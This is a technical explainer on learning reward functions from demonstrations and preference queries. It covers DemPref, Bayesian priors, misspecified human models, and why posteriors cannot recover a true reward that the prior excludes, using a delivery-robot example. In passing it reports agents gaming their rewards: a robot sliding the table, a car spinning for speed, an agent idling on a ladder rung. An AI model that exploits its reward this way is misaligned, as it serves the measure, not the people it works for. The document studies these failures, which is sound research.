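# When a prior learned from demonstrations excludes the true reward function

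## How do demonstrations become a prior over reward functions?

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system infers how people want it to behave from their actions and their answers to questions. The system learns a reward function, a rule that scores every possible behaviour by how good it is for the person the system serves. Once a robot has this rule, it can search for the behaviour with the highest score. Engineers can write the rule by hand, but they tend to leave something out. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi et al., 2019) cites a simulated robot that was supposed to slide a block across a table but learned to slide the whole table, and a simulated car that learned to spin in circles because it was rewarded for keeping up speed.

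Many roboticists learn the reward function from people in two steps. First, a person demonstrates the task, and the system turns the demonstrations into a probability distribution over reward functions. The system then shows the person pairs of behaviours, asks which one they prefer, and adjusts the distribution after each answer. Starting with demonstrations can greatly reduce the number of questions needed. But the resulting distribution may give little or no probability to the true reward function, the one the person actually holds, and it is not obvious that any number of answers will then correct it.

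### Scoring a trajectory

A trajectory is one complete behaviour: the sequence of states a robot passes through and the actions it takes on the way. Designers pick a handful of measurable features and summarise each trajectory ξ by a short list of numbers, Φ(ξ). Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, use a robot arm that carries a cup of coffee across a cluttered table, and four features matter there: distance from a laptop, height above the table, distance from a person, and how upright the cup stays. The reward is a weighted sum of the features:

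R(ξ) = w·Φ(ξ) = w₁Φ₁(ξ) + w₂Φ₂(ξ) + …

A positive weight on distance from the person means that further away is better, and a larger weight means that distance matters more. If the designers have fixed the features in advance, learning the reward function means learning the weights w. Palan and colleagues keep w inside the unit ball, the set of weight vectors of length one or less. This restriction loses little, because doubling every weight doesn't change how trajectories are ranked. The weight vectors in the ball make up the hypothesis space, the set of reward functions that the system can represent.

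### Turning behaviour into probabilities

The system holds a probability for each candidate w and revises it by Bayes' rule:

P(w | data) ∝ P(data | w) × P(w)

The last factor is the prior, the probability of w before seeing the data. The middle factor is the likelihood, the chance that a person with weights w would have produced exactly these data. Multiplying the two for every w and rescaling the results to sum to one gives the posterior, which can serve as the prior for the next piece of data. The support of a prior is the set of reward functions to which it gives positive probability. For a continuous range of weights, a reward function is in the support if every neighbourhood of its weights has positive probability.

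Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from recorded behaviour, the reverse of ordinary reinforcement learning, which learns behaviour from a reward function. Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, distinguishes IRL from imitation learning, which copies behaviour without first inferring the objective behind it.

None of this works without a behavioural model, an assumed link between a person's reward and what that person does. Nobody steers a robot arm perfectly, so the model has to allow for mistakes, and the usual choice is the Boltzmann-rational model, in which people choose better options exponentially more often. In the notation of Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, simplified a little, the chance that a person picks option c from a set of options is

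P(c | w) = exp(β·R(c)) / Σ exp(β·R(c′))

where the sum runs over every option c′ in the set. The parameter β sets how reliable the person is. At β = 0 the choice is random. With two options one unit of reward apart, a person with β = 1 picks the better one 73% of the time, and a person with β = 5 does so 99% of the time. Psychologists and economists used the model long before roboticists did. Jeon and colleagues also give a derivation: it is the least committal distribution (the one with maximum entropy) for somebody who on average comes within a fixed margin of the best available reward.

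The formula covers both kinds of feedback, and only the set of options differs. Somebody who demonstrates a task has, in effect, picked one trajectory out of all the trajectories they could have produced. Nobody writes that set down, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a designer who guesses it wrongly may infer a worse reward. In a preference query, a question asking which of two behaviours a person prefers, the options are simply the two behaviours on the screen. The formula then reduces to the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

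P(person prefers A to B) = σ(β·(R(A) − R(B))), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half at x = 0. Only the difference in reward between the two trajectories matters, so a query about two trajectories that agree on some feature gives no evidence about that feature's weight.

### The DemPref algorithm

Palan and colleagues at Stanford combined these pieces in an algorithm called DemPref, short for demonstrations and preferences. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) extended it and supplied most of the theory. DemPref starts with a uniform prior over the unit ball, under which no direction of w is more likely than any other.

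The person then gives one or more demonstrations, and the robot does not interfere. It treats the demonstrations as independent choices by a Boltzmann-rational person with reliability β^D and multiplies the prior by

exp(β^D · w·ΣΦ(ξ^D))

where the sum adds up the features of all the demonstrated trajectories. The result, b⁰, is the demonstration-derived prior. Weight vectors that score the demonstrations highly gain probability and the rest lose it, the more so the larger β^D is and the more demonstrations there are. Bıyık and colleagues set β^D to 0.02 in most of their experiments, against an implied reliability of 1 for answers to queries. A unit of reward therefore counts for fifty times less in a demonstration than in an answer.

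The Boltzmann formula has a denominator, the sum over everything the person could have done, which also changes with w. The update printed in both papers omits this denominator, but Jeon and colleagues keep it. Suppose every route open to the demonstrator has three units of speed. The demonstrator had no choice about speed, so the demonstration gives no evidence about how much speed matters. The speed terms cancel in the full formula, but without the denominator they remain, and weights that favour speed gain probability anyway.

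Next come the queries, and the robot chooses them. The 2019 version used a criterion known as volume removal, which looks for pairs where either answer would strike out as much probability as possible. Bıyık and colleagues found an awkward flaw in it: showing the same trajectory twice is an optimal query by this measure, because each answer is then exactly as likely as the other. They replaced it with information gain, which is the difference between two uncertainties:

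information gain = (the robot's uncertainty about the answer) − (the person's own expected uncertainty when answering)

For two identical trajectories, both terms equal one bit, the uncertainty of a fair coin toss, so the gain is zero. The gain is close to one bit, the maximum for a two-way question, when half of the probability lies on weights that make A the near-certain answer and half on weights that make B near-certain. The robot then cannot predict the answer, but the person can give it easily. Choosing questions with high gain therefore also avoids ones that are hard for people to answer, such as whether a car should merge at 24.9 or 25.1 miles per hour. The robot computes both terms from its current distribution, in practice using a finite sample of weight vectors, so it picks the questions that best separate the reward functions already plausible under that distribution.

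After each answer q to a query Q the robot applies Bayes' rule again, with the Bradley–Terry model as the likelihood:

bⁱ⁺¹(w) ∝ P(q | Q, w) · bⁱ(w)

The robot then looks for its next question. Each question can carry a penalty, such as the time it takes to answer, and the robot stops when no remaining question would yield enough information to outweigh its penalty. Palan and colleagues also tried a variant in which the person's demonstration stays on the screen as a third option until the person ranks something else above it.

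The method has spread beyond its original authors. *APReL* (Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh, 2021) packages it in a software library where the demonstration step is optional, and Merker and colleagues (2026) start from the same kind of demonstration-derived belief. With neural networks, too, researchers typically train a reward model on demonstrations and then fine-tune it on preferences, according to *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025). Here the demonstrations provide a starting point for training, which is looser than a prior because fine-tuning may overwrite information found only in the demonstrations.

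### Why demonstrations come first

A small grid world used by Jeon and colleagues illustrates the appeal of starting with demonstrations. A robot must reach a goal, and there is a rug in the way. If a person chooses between a path over the rug and one around it, both ending at the goal, the choice shows whether the rug is worth avoiding but not whether the goal is worth reaching. A demonstration provides evidence on both questions, because the demonstrator could have walked over the rug or stopped short of the goal and did neither. A robot that starts from a uniform prior and asks only yes-or-no questions can take a long time to find the right region of the ball. Palan and colleagues describe preferences as more accurate than demonstrations but less informative. They also point out that people answer queries by looking at what the robot does, whereas the quality of a demonstration depends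 on how well they can operate the machine. Demonstrations can therefore narrow the search before preference queries refine the estimate, and in the experiments this usually sped up learning.

Demonstrations require few interactions but can take a lot of effort. Merker and colleagues compared two groups of twelve people on a standard workload questionnaire, and average physical demand was 31.7 for guiding a robot arm by hand against 3.8 for answering queries. Demonstrations also do not always carry more information. When Jeon and colleagues let a robot choose its type of feedback, demonstrations were the best choice early on and comparisons were best later, though this result covers only the environments they tested. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) describes a simple environment with a few extreme options, which bring a large reward if they suit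 the person and an equally large penalty if they do not, and a larger number of conservative options with smaller stakes. Changing the environment's parameters changes which type of feedback is more informative.

Bıyık and colleagues proved that a robot that collects demonstrations first, and then chooses its queries by information gain, obtains at least as much information about w as a robot that asks first and sees the demonstrations afterwards. The proof splits the total information into what the demonstrations reveal about w and what the answers add once the demonstrations are known. The first part is the same in either order, but the second is at least as large when the demonstrations come first, because the robot can choose questions that complement them.

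The theorem assumes that demonstrators follow the Boltzmann model and that their demonstrations are passive, meaning that the person would have shown the same thing at any stage. It also assumes that answers depend only on the query and on w. "Information" here is an average that the robot computes under its initial prior and its models of how people act. The guarantee therefore applies only to people whom those models describe, which excludes a demonstrator with a habit that the Boltzmann model lacks. Such habits are a main reason why the prior may be wrong.

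The proof also has a weak point. The inequality is immediate for a single question, but DemPref asks a sequence of questions and picks them greedily, taking the best next question each time without planning ahead, because finding the best sequence is computationally intractable in general. The best first question need not belong to the best pair. Bıyık and colleagues concede elsewhere in the paper that greedy information gain is not guaranteed to get near the best sequence, yet the proof treats the greedy sequence as if it could not do worse than the one it is compared with. For long sequences, the theorem seems to give a good reason to start with demonstrations, but not a guarantee that doing so is better. Simulations of both orders did favour starting with demonstrations by a small margin.

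### A delivery robot

A small example makes the problem concrete. A delivery robot has two features to weigh, its speed and its distance from people, and its reward is

R = speed + θ × distance from people

This is w·Φ with the weight on speed fixed at 1, so θ is the only unknown. This convention differs from the unit ball, but the difference is harmless. The robot can take a "fast" route, which has one more unit of speed, or a "careful" route, which has one more unit of distance. The careful route's reward is higher by θ − 1, so a person with reliability β = 1 picks it with probability σ(θ − 1).

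The robot's user has θ = 2, so a unit of distance is worth two units of speed. But while demonstrating the job, the user attended to speed and passed close to people. Merker and colleagues describe the same lapse, in which someone teaching a robot to carry a mug of coffee pays little attention to how close it comes to a bystander. The robot infers from such demonstrations that distance matters little or not at all, and its prior puts half its mass on θ = 0 and half on θ = 0.5.

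| θ | Reward of "careful" minus "fast" | Chance that the person picks "careful" | Prior probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0.27 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.38 | 0.5 |
| 2 (true) | +1 | 0.73 | 0 |

The reward formula can express θ = 2 as easily as θ = 0.5, but θ = 2 lies outside the support of the prior. This is a case of what statisticians call misspecification, where the truth is not among the hypotheses considered. The example is deliberately extreme. The DemPref update, computed exactly over the whole ball, would leave every weight vector some probability, however small, because an exponential is never exactly zero. But a robot that keeps only a short list of candidate values gives zero probability to any value not on the list.

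Before it asks any questions, the robot expects the person to pick "careful" about 32% of the time, the average of its two hypotheses' predictions, but the real figure is 73%. The fast route is best under both hypotheses, so the robot takes it, and each delivery gives the person one unit less true reward than the careful route would. This loss is called regret.

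## How can demonstrations rule out the true reward?

The delivery robot's prior gives zero probability to the user's true reward function, θ = 2. Other priors give the true reward function very little probability. Some priors exclude it without changing the robot's behaviour, because they include another reward function that ranks behaviours in the same way. Only the first two cases do harm, and they have different causes.

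### Zero, tiny and harmless

A missing feature is the hardest cause of zero probability to remove. If the delivery robot's user also dislikes noise, and noise is not among the features, then no choice of weights can represent what the user wants. The demonstrations did not create this gap, but they can make the robot misjudge the features it does have. For example, if quiet routes happen to be slow, a user who demonstrates them will seem to dislike speed.

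Sampling can also exclude the true reward. Bıyık and colleagues draw a finite sample of weight vectors with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which moves through the ball and spends more time where the probability is higher. A region with little probability may supply no samples, and a robot that only reweights its original samples cannot recover that region. DemPref instead draws new samples from the updated distribution after each answer, so the region can reappear once the answers make it more probable.

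Many IRL methods return only the single reward function that makes the demonstrations most likely, because this scales better to high-dimensional problems than computing a full posterior (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022, *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*). A prior built from such a point estimate gives every other reward function zero probability.

A prior that gives the true reward a tiny probability does not exclude it, because the reward is still in the prior's support. The usual cause of such a low probability is overconfidence, meaning the robot treats the demonstrations as stronger evidence than they are.

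Harmless exclusion is possible because different reward functions can lead to the same behaviour. If a prior contains 2R but not R, the robot can still plan exactly as the user would like. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how far this equivalence goes. They compare policies, which are rules that give the probability of each action in each state. They score a policy by its expected total reward, where each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ. Their theorem states that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order if and only if some combination of three changes turns one into the other:

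- **Positive rescaling** multiplies every reward by the same positive number.
- **Potential shaping** assigns any number h(s) to each state s and adds γ·h(s′) − h(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′.
- **Redistribution** changes the rewards for different next states but keeps the expected reward of every action in every state the same.

Potential shaping can give the robot a bonus for entering a corridor and deduct the same amount when it leaves, so no route gains by it. Redistribution can add a point when a step on a slippery floor lands the robot to the left and subtract a point when it lands to the right. If both landings are equally likely, these changes cancel on average.

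A weaker kind of equivalence, in which only the best policies agree, is often enough. If the delivery robot's prior contained θ = 1.5 instead of θ = 2, the robot would still take the careful route. It would wrongly rank some other routes, though. Suppose a third route has one more unit of distance than the fast route and 1.75 units less speed, so that it beats the fast route only if θ is above 1.75. The robot would rank this route below the fast one. But the careful route beats both, so the robot loses no reward from this mistake while the careful route is open.

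Whether an exclusion is harmless depends on the environment. Skalse and Abate show that under the standard behavioural models, a learned reward may no longer give the right optimal policies once the environment's dynamics or the discount factor change. Rescaling the reward also changes the answers the robot predicts. If β stays at 1, it expects the user to pick the careful route 73% of the time under R but 88% under 2R.

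### How demonstrations make a robot overconfident

DemPref's published update multiplies the prior by exp(β^D · w·ΣΦ) and leaves out the denominator of the Boltzmann formula. Suppose that a person gives n demonstrations with the same feature vector Φ, and that β^D times the length of Φ is 5. The density is highest for the unit-length weight vector that points in the same direction as Φ. For a true weight vector of the same length at an angle φ from that direction,

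density at the truth ÷ density at the peak = exp(−5n(1 − cos φ))

At 60°, the cosine is one half and the ratio is exp(−2.5n), which is 8% after one demonstration, about 0.06% after three and roughly one part in 70 billion after ten.

A region with very low probability can then end up with zero probability because the robot draws no samples from it. With three features, only about 0.1% of the distribution lies 60° or more from the peak after three demonstrations. A robot that draws 100 independent samples has about a 90% chance of drawing none from that region. The figure of 5 for β^D times the length of the summed features is an illustration. At the published β^D of 0.02, that length would need to be 250. Whether it is that large depends on the units and on how many time steps the robot adds up.

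The missing denominator matters because it is what would stop the drift. In the full formula, the slope of the log-likelihood with respect to w is

β^D × (features of the demonstration − average features that a person with weights w would produce)

With the Boltzmann model's denominator, the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to w is proportional to the demonstrations' average features minus the features the model expects, so it vanishes when the two match. Without the denominator, only the first term remains. The gradient then never shrinks, and probability concentrates at the edge of the ball of allowed weights, in the direction of the demonstrations' average features. The true weights generally point in a different direction, even if the demonstrator follows the Boltzmann model perfectly, so further demonstrations make the robot more confident in the wrong weights.

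The direction in which a demonstration shifts the probability of θ even depends on where the designers put the zero of each feature. Suppose the fast route scores 0 on distance from people and the careful route scores 1. A demonstration of the fast route then multiplies the probability of each θ by exp(0), so it gives no evidence about θ. If the designers add 1 to both scores, the same demonstration multiplies the probability by exp(β^D·θ), which favours larger values of θ even though the user passed up the extra distance. In the full formula the shift cancels, and the demonstration counts against large θ on either scale.

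Even with the denominator restored, the update remains overconfident because it also treats demonstrations as independent. Suppose the delivery robot starts with equal probabilities on θ = 0, 0.5 and 2, uses the full formula with β = 1, and repeatedly sees its distracted user take the fast route. The probability of θ = 2 falls from 33% to 17% after one demonstration, 0.5% after five and 0.004% after ten. If the same lapse of attention caused all ten, they provide little more evidence than one. In one simulated task, Palan and colleagues found that three poor demonstrations worked worse than one, which they attribute to a prior concentrated further from the truth.

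### When the model of the demonstrator is wrong

The distracted user violates the Boltzmann model, and so does everyone to some extent. Skalse and Abate (2024) observe in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a full account of how preferences produce behaviour would answer many of the main questions of psychology. A robot's behavioural model will therefore always be somewhat wrong, and it matters how wrong it can be before the inferred reward function is wrong too.

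In their 2023 paper, Skalse and Abate answer this for a robot with unlimited data, which observes the person's policy exactly. Suppose that the robot assumes a behavioural model f but the person follows a model g. Skalse and Abate call f robust to g if every reward function that explains the policy under f ranks policies in the same order as the true one. (They also require that f and g differ, that f gives the right ranking when it is correct, and that g never produces a policy that is impossible under f.) For the Boltzmann-rational model, applied to each action in turn, the theorem reads:

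*Let f be a Boltzmann-rational model whose reliability β may be any positive function of the reward function. Then f is robust to g if and only if g is a different model of the same kind.*

A robot can be wrong about how reliable people are and still recover the right ranking, but any other mistake can make the ranking wrong. The conditions are much looser if the robot only needs to identify the best policies. The Boltzmann model then works for anyone who gives every action some chance and takes the best actions most often. The distracted user doesn't meet even these conditions, because they mostly demonstrate the fast route, while θ = 2 makes the careful one better. A model in which people always act optimally leaves no room for error. A third common model, in which people maximise reward plus a bonus for randomness, preserves the ranking only if the size of the bonus is the sole error.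 Of the three, this model is the closest to DemPref's, which scores whole trajectories.

None of these models is robust to a wrong discount factor or a wrong assumption about how actions change the world. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that even a small error of this sort can do more than a little harm, contrary to what Skalse and Abate had supposed a year earlier. The paper measures the distance between two reward functions from 0, when they rank policies the same way, to 1, when they rank them in opposite order. However small the error in the discount factor, there is some true reward function for which the inferred one can be at least 0.5 away, and a distance of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60° in the paper's geometry.

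Small errors in the observed policy can be worse still, with a distance close to 1. The simplest case is a person with very weak preferences. At β = 1, somebody who prefers A to B by 0.01 units of reward picks A 50.25% of the time, while somebody with the opposite preference picks it 49.75% of the time. A slight error in the observed frequencies can therefore reverse the inferred preference, and a robot that acts on that preference optimises the opposite of what the person wants.

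Hong and colleagues also prove that a small error in the human model can cause a large error in what the robot infers. In any environment with continuous actions, for any assumed model and any set of demonstrations, they can construct a demonstrator who is as close to the model as one likes in every state, but for whom the squared error in the inferred parameters exceeds half of its largest possible value. They measure closeness by the KL divergence, which is the average evidence per observation that distinguishes the true distribution of actions from the assumed one.

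Their example has a single action between 0 and 1 and a parameter θ. Higher actions are better when θ is near 1, and lower ones are better when θ is near 0. The person has θ near 0 but irrationally overvalues a tiny interval around the action 1. The interval is so narrow that the person's behaviour hardly differs from what the model predicts, but the one demonstration falls inside it, so the robot concludes that θ is near 1. This demonstrator is contrived, because the irrationality has to affect exactly the action that was demonstrated.

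Hong and colleagues then prove a reassuring result under an extra condition, strong log-concavity. Roughly, it requires the log-probability of each action to curve downwards as the reward parameters change, with a curvature of at least some c > 0. In that case

expected squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2/c) × KL divergence between the person and the model

With plenty of data, the robot picks the parameters that fit best under its model. The true parameters fit worse than these by at most the KL divergence. Because of the curvature, any parameters at a distance d from the best-fitting ones fit worse by at least (c/2)·d². So for the true parameters, d² is at most 2/c times the divergence.

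In their experiments, the two errors did fall together. In small grid worlds, simulated demonstrators underestimated how often they would slip, or cared too little about later rewards. In Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a pad, simulated demonstrators misjudged the engines or had not finished learning. Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing the game, who tended to crash because they misjudged gravity, and trained a policy to imitate them. As the researchers blended more of this policy into the robot's model, the error in the inferred reward shrank. This is encouraging, but the robot had only one unknown number to infer in each task, and the blend moved towards the policy that had produced the data, which no designer has.

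On discount factors, Hong and colleagues derive a bound that shrinks in proportion to the error, while Skalse and Abate prove that no error is small enough to be safe. Both results are correct, because Hong and colleagues' assumptions exclude the dangerous cases. Skalse and Abate allow every possible reward function, including pairs that differ only by potential shaping and so produce the same policy. If the reward parameters include such a pair, the log-probabilities cannot curve downwards everywhere between the two, so no positive c exists and the bound does not apply.

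Even where the bound applies, it can be too loose to help. In a setting like the paper's grid worlds, with five actions, rewards of up to 3, an assumed discount factor of 0.98 and a true one of 0.97, it allows a KL divergence of 500 nats. If a person always takes the same action and the model gives all five equal probability, the divergence is only 1.6 nats. The reassuring evidence therefore comes mainly from the experiments.

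Skalse and Abate object to the assumptions because most real data fit more than one reward function equally well, and because two reward functions can have similar parameters but opposite rankings. Hong and colleagues' conditions are more plausible for a robot with a few fixed features, and a better model of people should usually mean a better prior. Restricting the reward functions in this way can remove the pairs that Skalse and Abate describe, but they note that it helps only if the true reward function is among those left.

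### Options that the demonstrator never had

A common modelling error is to be wrong about which options the person was choosing between. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because they never noticed the cheaper packet beside it. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will infer that they like flashy packaging and high prices.

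The delivery robot can make the same mistake. Suppose building work has closed the careful route on the day of the demonstrations. The user has to take the fast route, so even ten demonstrations give no evidence about θ. If the robot assumes both routes were open, its probability for θ = 2 still falls to 0.004%.

Freedman and colleagues simulated such errors in four grid worlds containing lava, with a robot whose prior included the true reward function. A simulated person chose the best demonstration from their real options, and the robot interpreted it as a choice from a different set. The researchers varied whether the person could choose the best demonstration overall and how the two sets overlapped, with 24 runs for each combination. They measured regret relative to a robot that knows the real options, so regret can be negative when a mistake happens to help.

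| Could the person give the best demonstration? | Options that the robot assumed | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Only some of the real ones | 0.04 |
| Yes | All the real ones and some others | −0.04 |
| Yes | Some of the real ones and some others | −0.001 |
| No | All the real ones and some others | 0.23 |
| No | Some of the real ones and some others | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so most errors did not change what the robot did. The mean in the last row is high because of a few cases with very high regret, the worst at 24.7. In one such case, the person had two bad paths to choose from and demonstrated the slightly better one. The robot's assumed set left out the worse path and included shorter ones with less lava. This made the demonstrated path the worst in the assumed set, so the robot concluded that the person preferred longer paths with more lava, the opposite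 of the truth.

This can happen only if the robot leaves out real options that were worse than the demonstration. Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest that designers err on the side of assuming too many options. This limits the damage but does not prevent it. In a fifth grid world, the robot considered every path that the person did, plus one that avoided the lava without ending at the goal, and the regret was 0.67.

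### Mistaking means for ends

People often choose something because of what it leads to. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that watches Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. If she enjoys vegetables, the assistant should cook them more often. If she dislikes them and eats them for her health, it should look for healthier ice cream. An assistant that mistakes the second case for the first puts its probability on reward functions that assign reward to eating vegetables rather than to her health.

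DemPref's shortened update is open to this confusion. If waiting is one of the features, every second a demonstrator spends waiting for a lift counts as evidence that they value waiting, even if no route avoids the lift.

Rewarding useful intermediate steps can do far more harm than making a robot imitate people's methods. Marklund and colleagues show this with a three-state world. The agent starts in a common state with reward 0. Each attempt to leave succeeds with a small probability ε and takes the agent to an intermediate state with reward −1. From there it can stay or move on to the goal, which pays a large reward M and sends it back to the start. The best policy always moves on, and in the extended version of their paper they calculate its average reward per step as ε(M − 1)/(1 + 2ε). With ε = 1/15 and M = 20, that is about 1.1.

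Suppose the robot's reward function blends each state's true reward with its value, the reward a person can expect to collect from there onwards. The intermediate state has a low reward but a high value, since the goal is one step away. With these numbers, a blend with 13% value is enough to make staying there forever the best policy under the robot's reward function. The robot then gets a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible average. As M grows and ε shrinks, smaller and smaller shares of value have the same effect.

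The damage occurs because the agent in this world cannot revisit the goal often but can easily linger one step short of it. Marklund and colleagues find both properties in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game where the player must climb a ladder on the way to a key. An agent trained on a learned reward function climbed to the top rung and stayed there.

Their theorem about how such blends arise concerns comparisons rather than demonstrations. It assumes that people compare single steps from the same state and judge each step partly by the value of the state where it ends. The standard learning method models the choice as depending only on rewards collected during the step. With unlimited data from such comparisons, it learns the value function, up to a constant, instead of the reward function. Preference queries, which are meant to correct the prior, can therefore also introduce this confusion.

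## What does preference feedback do when the true reward has zero probability?

After the demonstrations, the delivery robot's prior puts half its probability on θ = 0, half on θ = 0.5 and none on θ = 2, the user's real value. The robot now shows the user pairs of routes and asks which they prefer. Even if the user answers unlimited questions honestly and follows the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1, the robot will never learn that θ = 2.

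### Why zero stays zero

After each answer, Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of every reward function by its likelihood and rescales the results. A reward function that starts with zero probability therefore stays at zero, however well it explains the answers. The same holds for a continuous range of weights, because an integral over a region with no prior probability is still zero. *On convergence rates of Bayesian predictive densities and posterior distributions* (Martin and Hong, 2018) treats it as trivial that the posterior cannot concentrate around the truth if some set containing the truth has zero prior probability.

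After twenty questions about the fast and careful routes, the user's answers typically favour θ = 2 over θ = 0.5 by about 170 to 1. If θ = 2 had even a small positive prior probability, enough such answers would eventually overcome the prior. Because its prior probability is zero, its posterior probability stays at zero no matter how the user answers.

### Where the probability goes

The posterior has to add up to one, so the probability must go to reward functions in the support. It usually collects on the one whose predicted answers are closest to the real ones. If the person picks option A with probability p and a candidate reward function predicts q, the distance between the two is the KL divergence

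KL(p‖q) = p·ln(p/q) + (1 − p)·ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

measured in nats. Let D(w) be the average of this quantity over the questions that the robot asks. The pseudo-true reward, w\*, is the reward function in the support with the smallest D(w).

Suppose that the list of candidates is finite, the robot draws its questions independently from a fixed distribution, each answer depends only on the question asked, and no candidate gives zero probability to an answer the person might give. If a single candidate w\* minimises D, its posterior probability tends to 1 as the answers accumulate.

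To prove this, compare w\* with any rival w after n answers a₁, …, aₙ to questions Q₁, …, Qₙ:

ln [P(w | answers) / P(w\* | answers)] = ln [P(w) / P(w\*)] + Σ ln [P(aᵢ | Qᵢ, w) / P(aᵢ | Qᵢ, w\*)]

The first term on the right is constant. Each term in the sum has mean D(w\*) − D(w), which is negative because w\* fits best. By the law of large numbers, the sum therefore falls roughly in proportion to n, and the rival's odds shrink exponentially. If there are finitely many rivals, their total probability also goes to zero. The prior's exact probabilities affect only the first term, so in the long run it matters only which candidates the prior includes.

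Suppose the delivery robot keeps asking whether the user prefers the fast or the careful route. The user picks "careful" 73% of the time. The KL divergence from these answers is 0.462 nats for θ = 0 and 0.257 nats for θ = 0.5, so each answer favours θ = 0.5 by 0.205 nats on average. Over 20 answers this adds up to 4.1 nats, or odds of about 60 to 1. (The exact odds depend on luck: they are 44 to 1 if the user picks "careful" 14 times and 73 to 1 if they do so 15 times.)

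The robot is now about 98% sure that θ = 0.5. The fast route is still best at that value, so the robot takes it, although the user rejects it 73% of the time. Another 20 answers raise the odds to about 3,600 to 1, but the robot still takes the fast route, and the regret stays at one unit per delivery.

### When the posterior does not settle

Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013), in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, trace the study of this convergence back to a 1966 paper by the statistician R. H. Berk. The standard result for infinite hypothesis spaces comes from Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*. It has two main conditions, both stated for a distance ε that shrinks as the number of observations n grows:

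- The prior gives a neighbourhood of size ε around the pseudo-truth a probability of at least exp(−L·n·ε²), for some constant L.
- The hypothesis space is not too complex: about exp(n·ε²) suitable convex sets are enough to cover the rivals at any given distance beyond ε.

The posterior probability of everything more than a fixed multiple of ε from the pseudo-truth then tends to zero. A robot with a few bounded features and weights inside a ball easily meets these conditions if its prior is spread over the ball. In less simple cases, convergence can fail in several ways.

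Two candidates may fit equally well. For example, suppose a user with θ = 1 is indifferent between the two routes, and the robot considers only θ = 0.5 and θ = 1.5. Each answer moves the log-odds by half a nat, with either direction equally likely. After 100 answers the log-odds are typically about 5 nats from zero, so the robot is often more than 100 to 1 sure of one value purely by chance. Kleijn and van der Vaart extend their theorem to such ties, but they show only that the posterior concentrates around the set of best candidates, not that it settles on one of them.

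Ramamoorthi and colleagues construct examples in infinite spaces where the prior gives positive probability to every KL neighbourhood of the closest distribution, yet the posterior does not concentrate around that distribution. This happens because a Bayesian predicts by averaging over candidates. If the set of candidates is not convex, the average may lie outside the set and fit better than any single candidate.

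Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, produced this failure in ordinary regression. They tossed a fair coin for each data point. On heads, x was random and y was pure noise around zero, and on tails both were exactly zero. The candidates were models of increasing complexity, such as polynomials, that all assumed noise of constant size. The best candidate, a flat line, had substantial prior probability. But as the data accumulated, the posterior moved towards ever more complicated models, which predicted badly. In a single model with a large but finite number of terms, the posterior eventually reached the best candidate, but only after far more data than a correct model would need.

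The mistake was assuming that the noise is the same everywhere. A robot that uses one value of β for both easy and hard questions makes a similar assumption. A robot like DemPref's has four or five features, which leave little room for elaborate fits, so this failure is more of a concern for large learned models.

### The answer depends on the questions

D(w) is an average over questions, so a different mix of questions can produce a different pseudo-true reward. In *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias*, Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022) introduce this problem with the example of fitting a straight line to a curve, where the slope of the best line depends on which part of the curve supplies the data. If the candidates include the true curve, data from one part are enough to identify the rest.

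Suppose the delivery robot's prior had been split between θ = 0.5 and θ = 4, with the true value still at 2. The robot could ask about the fast and careful routes, or whether the user wants an extra unit of distance with no loss of speed.

| Question | User picks more distance | θ = 0.5 predicts | θ = 4 predicts | KL divergence, θ = 0.5 | KL divergence, θ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast or careful route? | 73% | 38% | 95% | 0.257 | 0.273 |
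| Extra distance at no cost? | 88% | 62% | 98% | 0.168 | 0.130 |

If the robot asks only the second question, it settles on θ = 4 and takes the careful route, which the user prefers. If it asks only the first, it slowly settles on θ = 0.5 and takes the fast route, even though it asked about this exact choice and the user mostly said "careful". This happens because KL divergence rises steeply for confident mistakes. Under θ = 4, the user should pick "fast" only 5% of the time, but they pick it 27% of the time.

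*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) proves that the same weighting occurs in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. With unlimited data, DPO finds the expressible reward function closest to the true one in KL divergence, weighting each pair of responses by how often it was compared.

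In one example, three responses have true rewards of 1, 2 and 0, but the model can only assign them α, −α and 0, respectively. If nearly all comparisons are between the first and third responses, the best fit is α = 1, which ranks the first response above the second and reverses their true order. Training on this reward then lowers the average true reward below its starting point. If the comparisons are mostly between the second and third responses, the best fit is α = −2, even though people answer equally honestly in both cases.

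### When the robot chooses its own questions

DemPref picks questions by information gain, which it computes from its own distribution. In the example where θ is 0.5 or 4, the question about the fast and careful routes has a gain of 0.30 bits when the two values are equally likely, compared with 0.17 bits for the question about free distance. The route question also has the higher gain when the robot is nearly sure of either value, so the robot will ask that question, which leads it to the wrong route.

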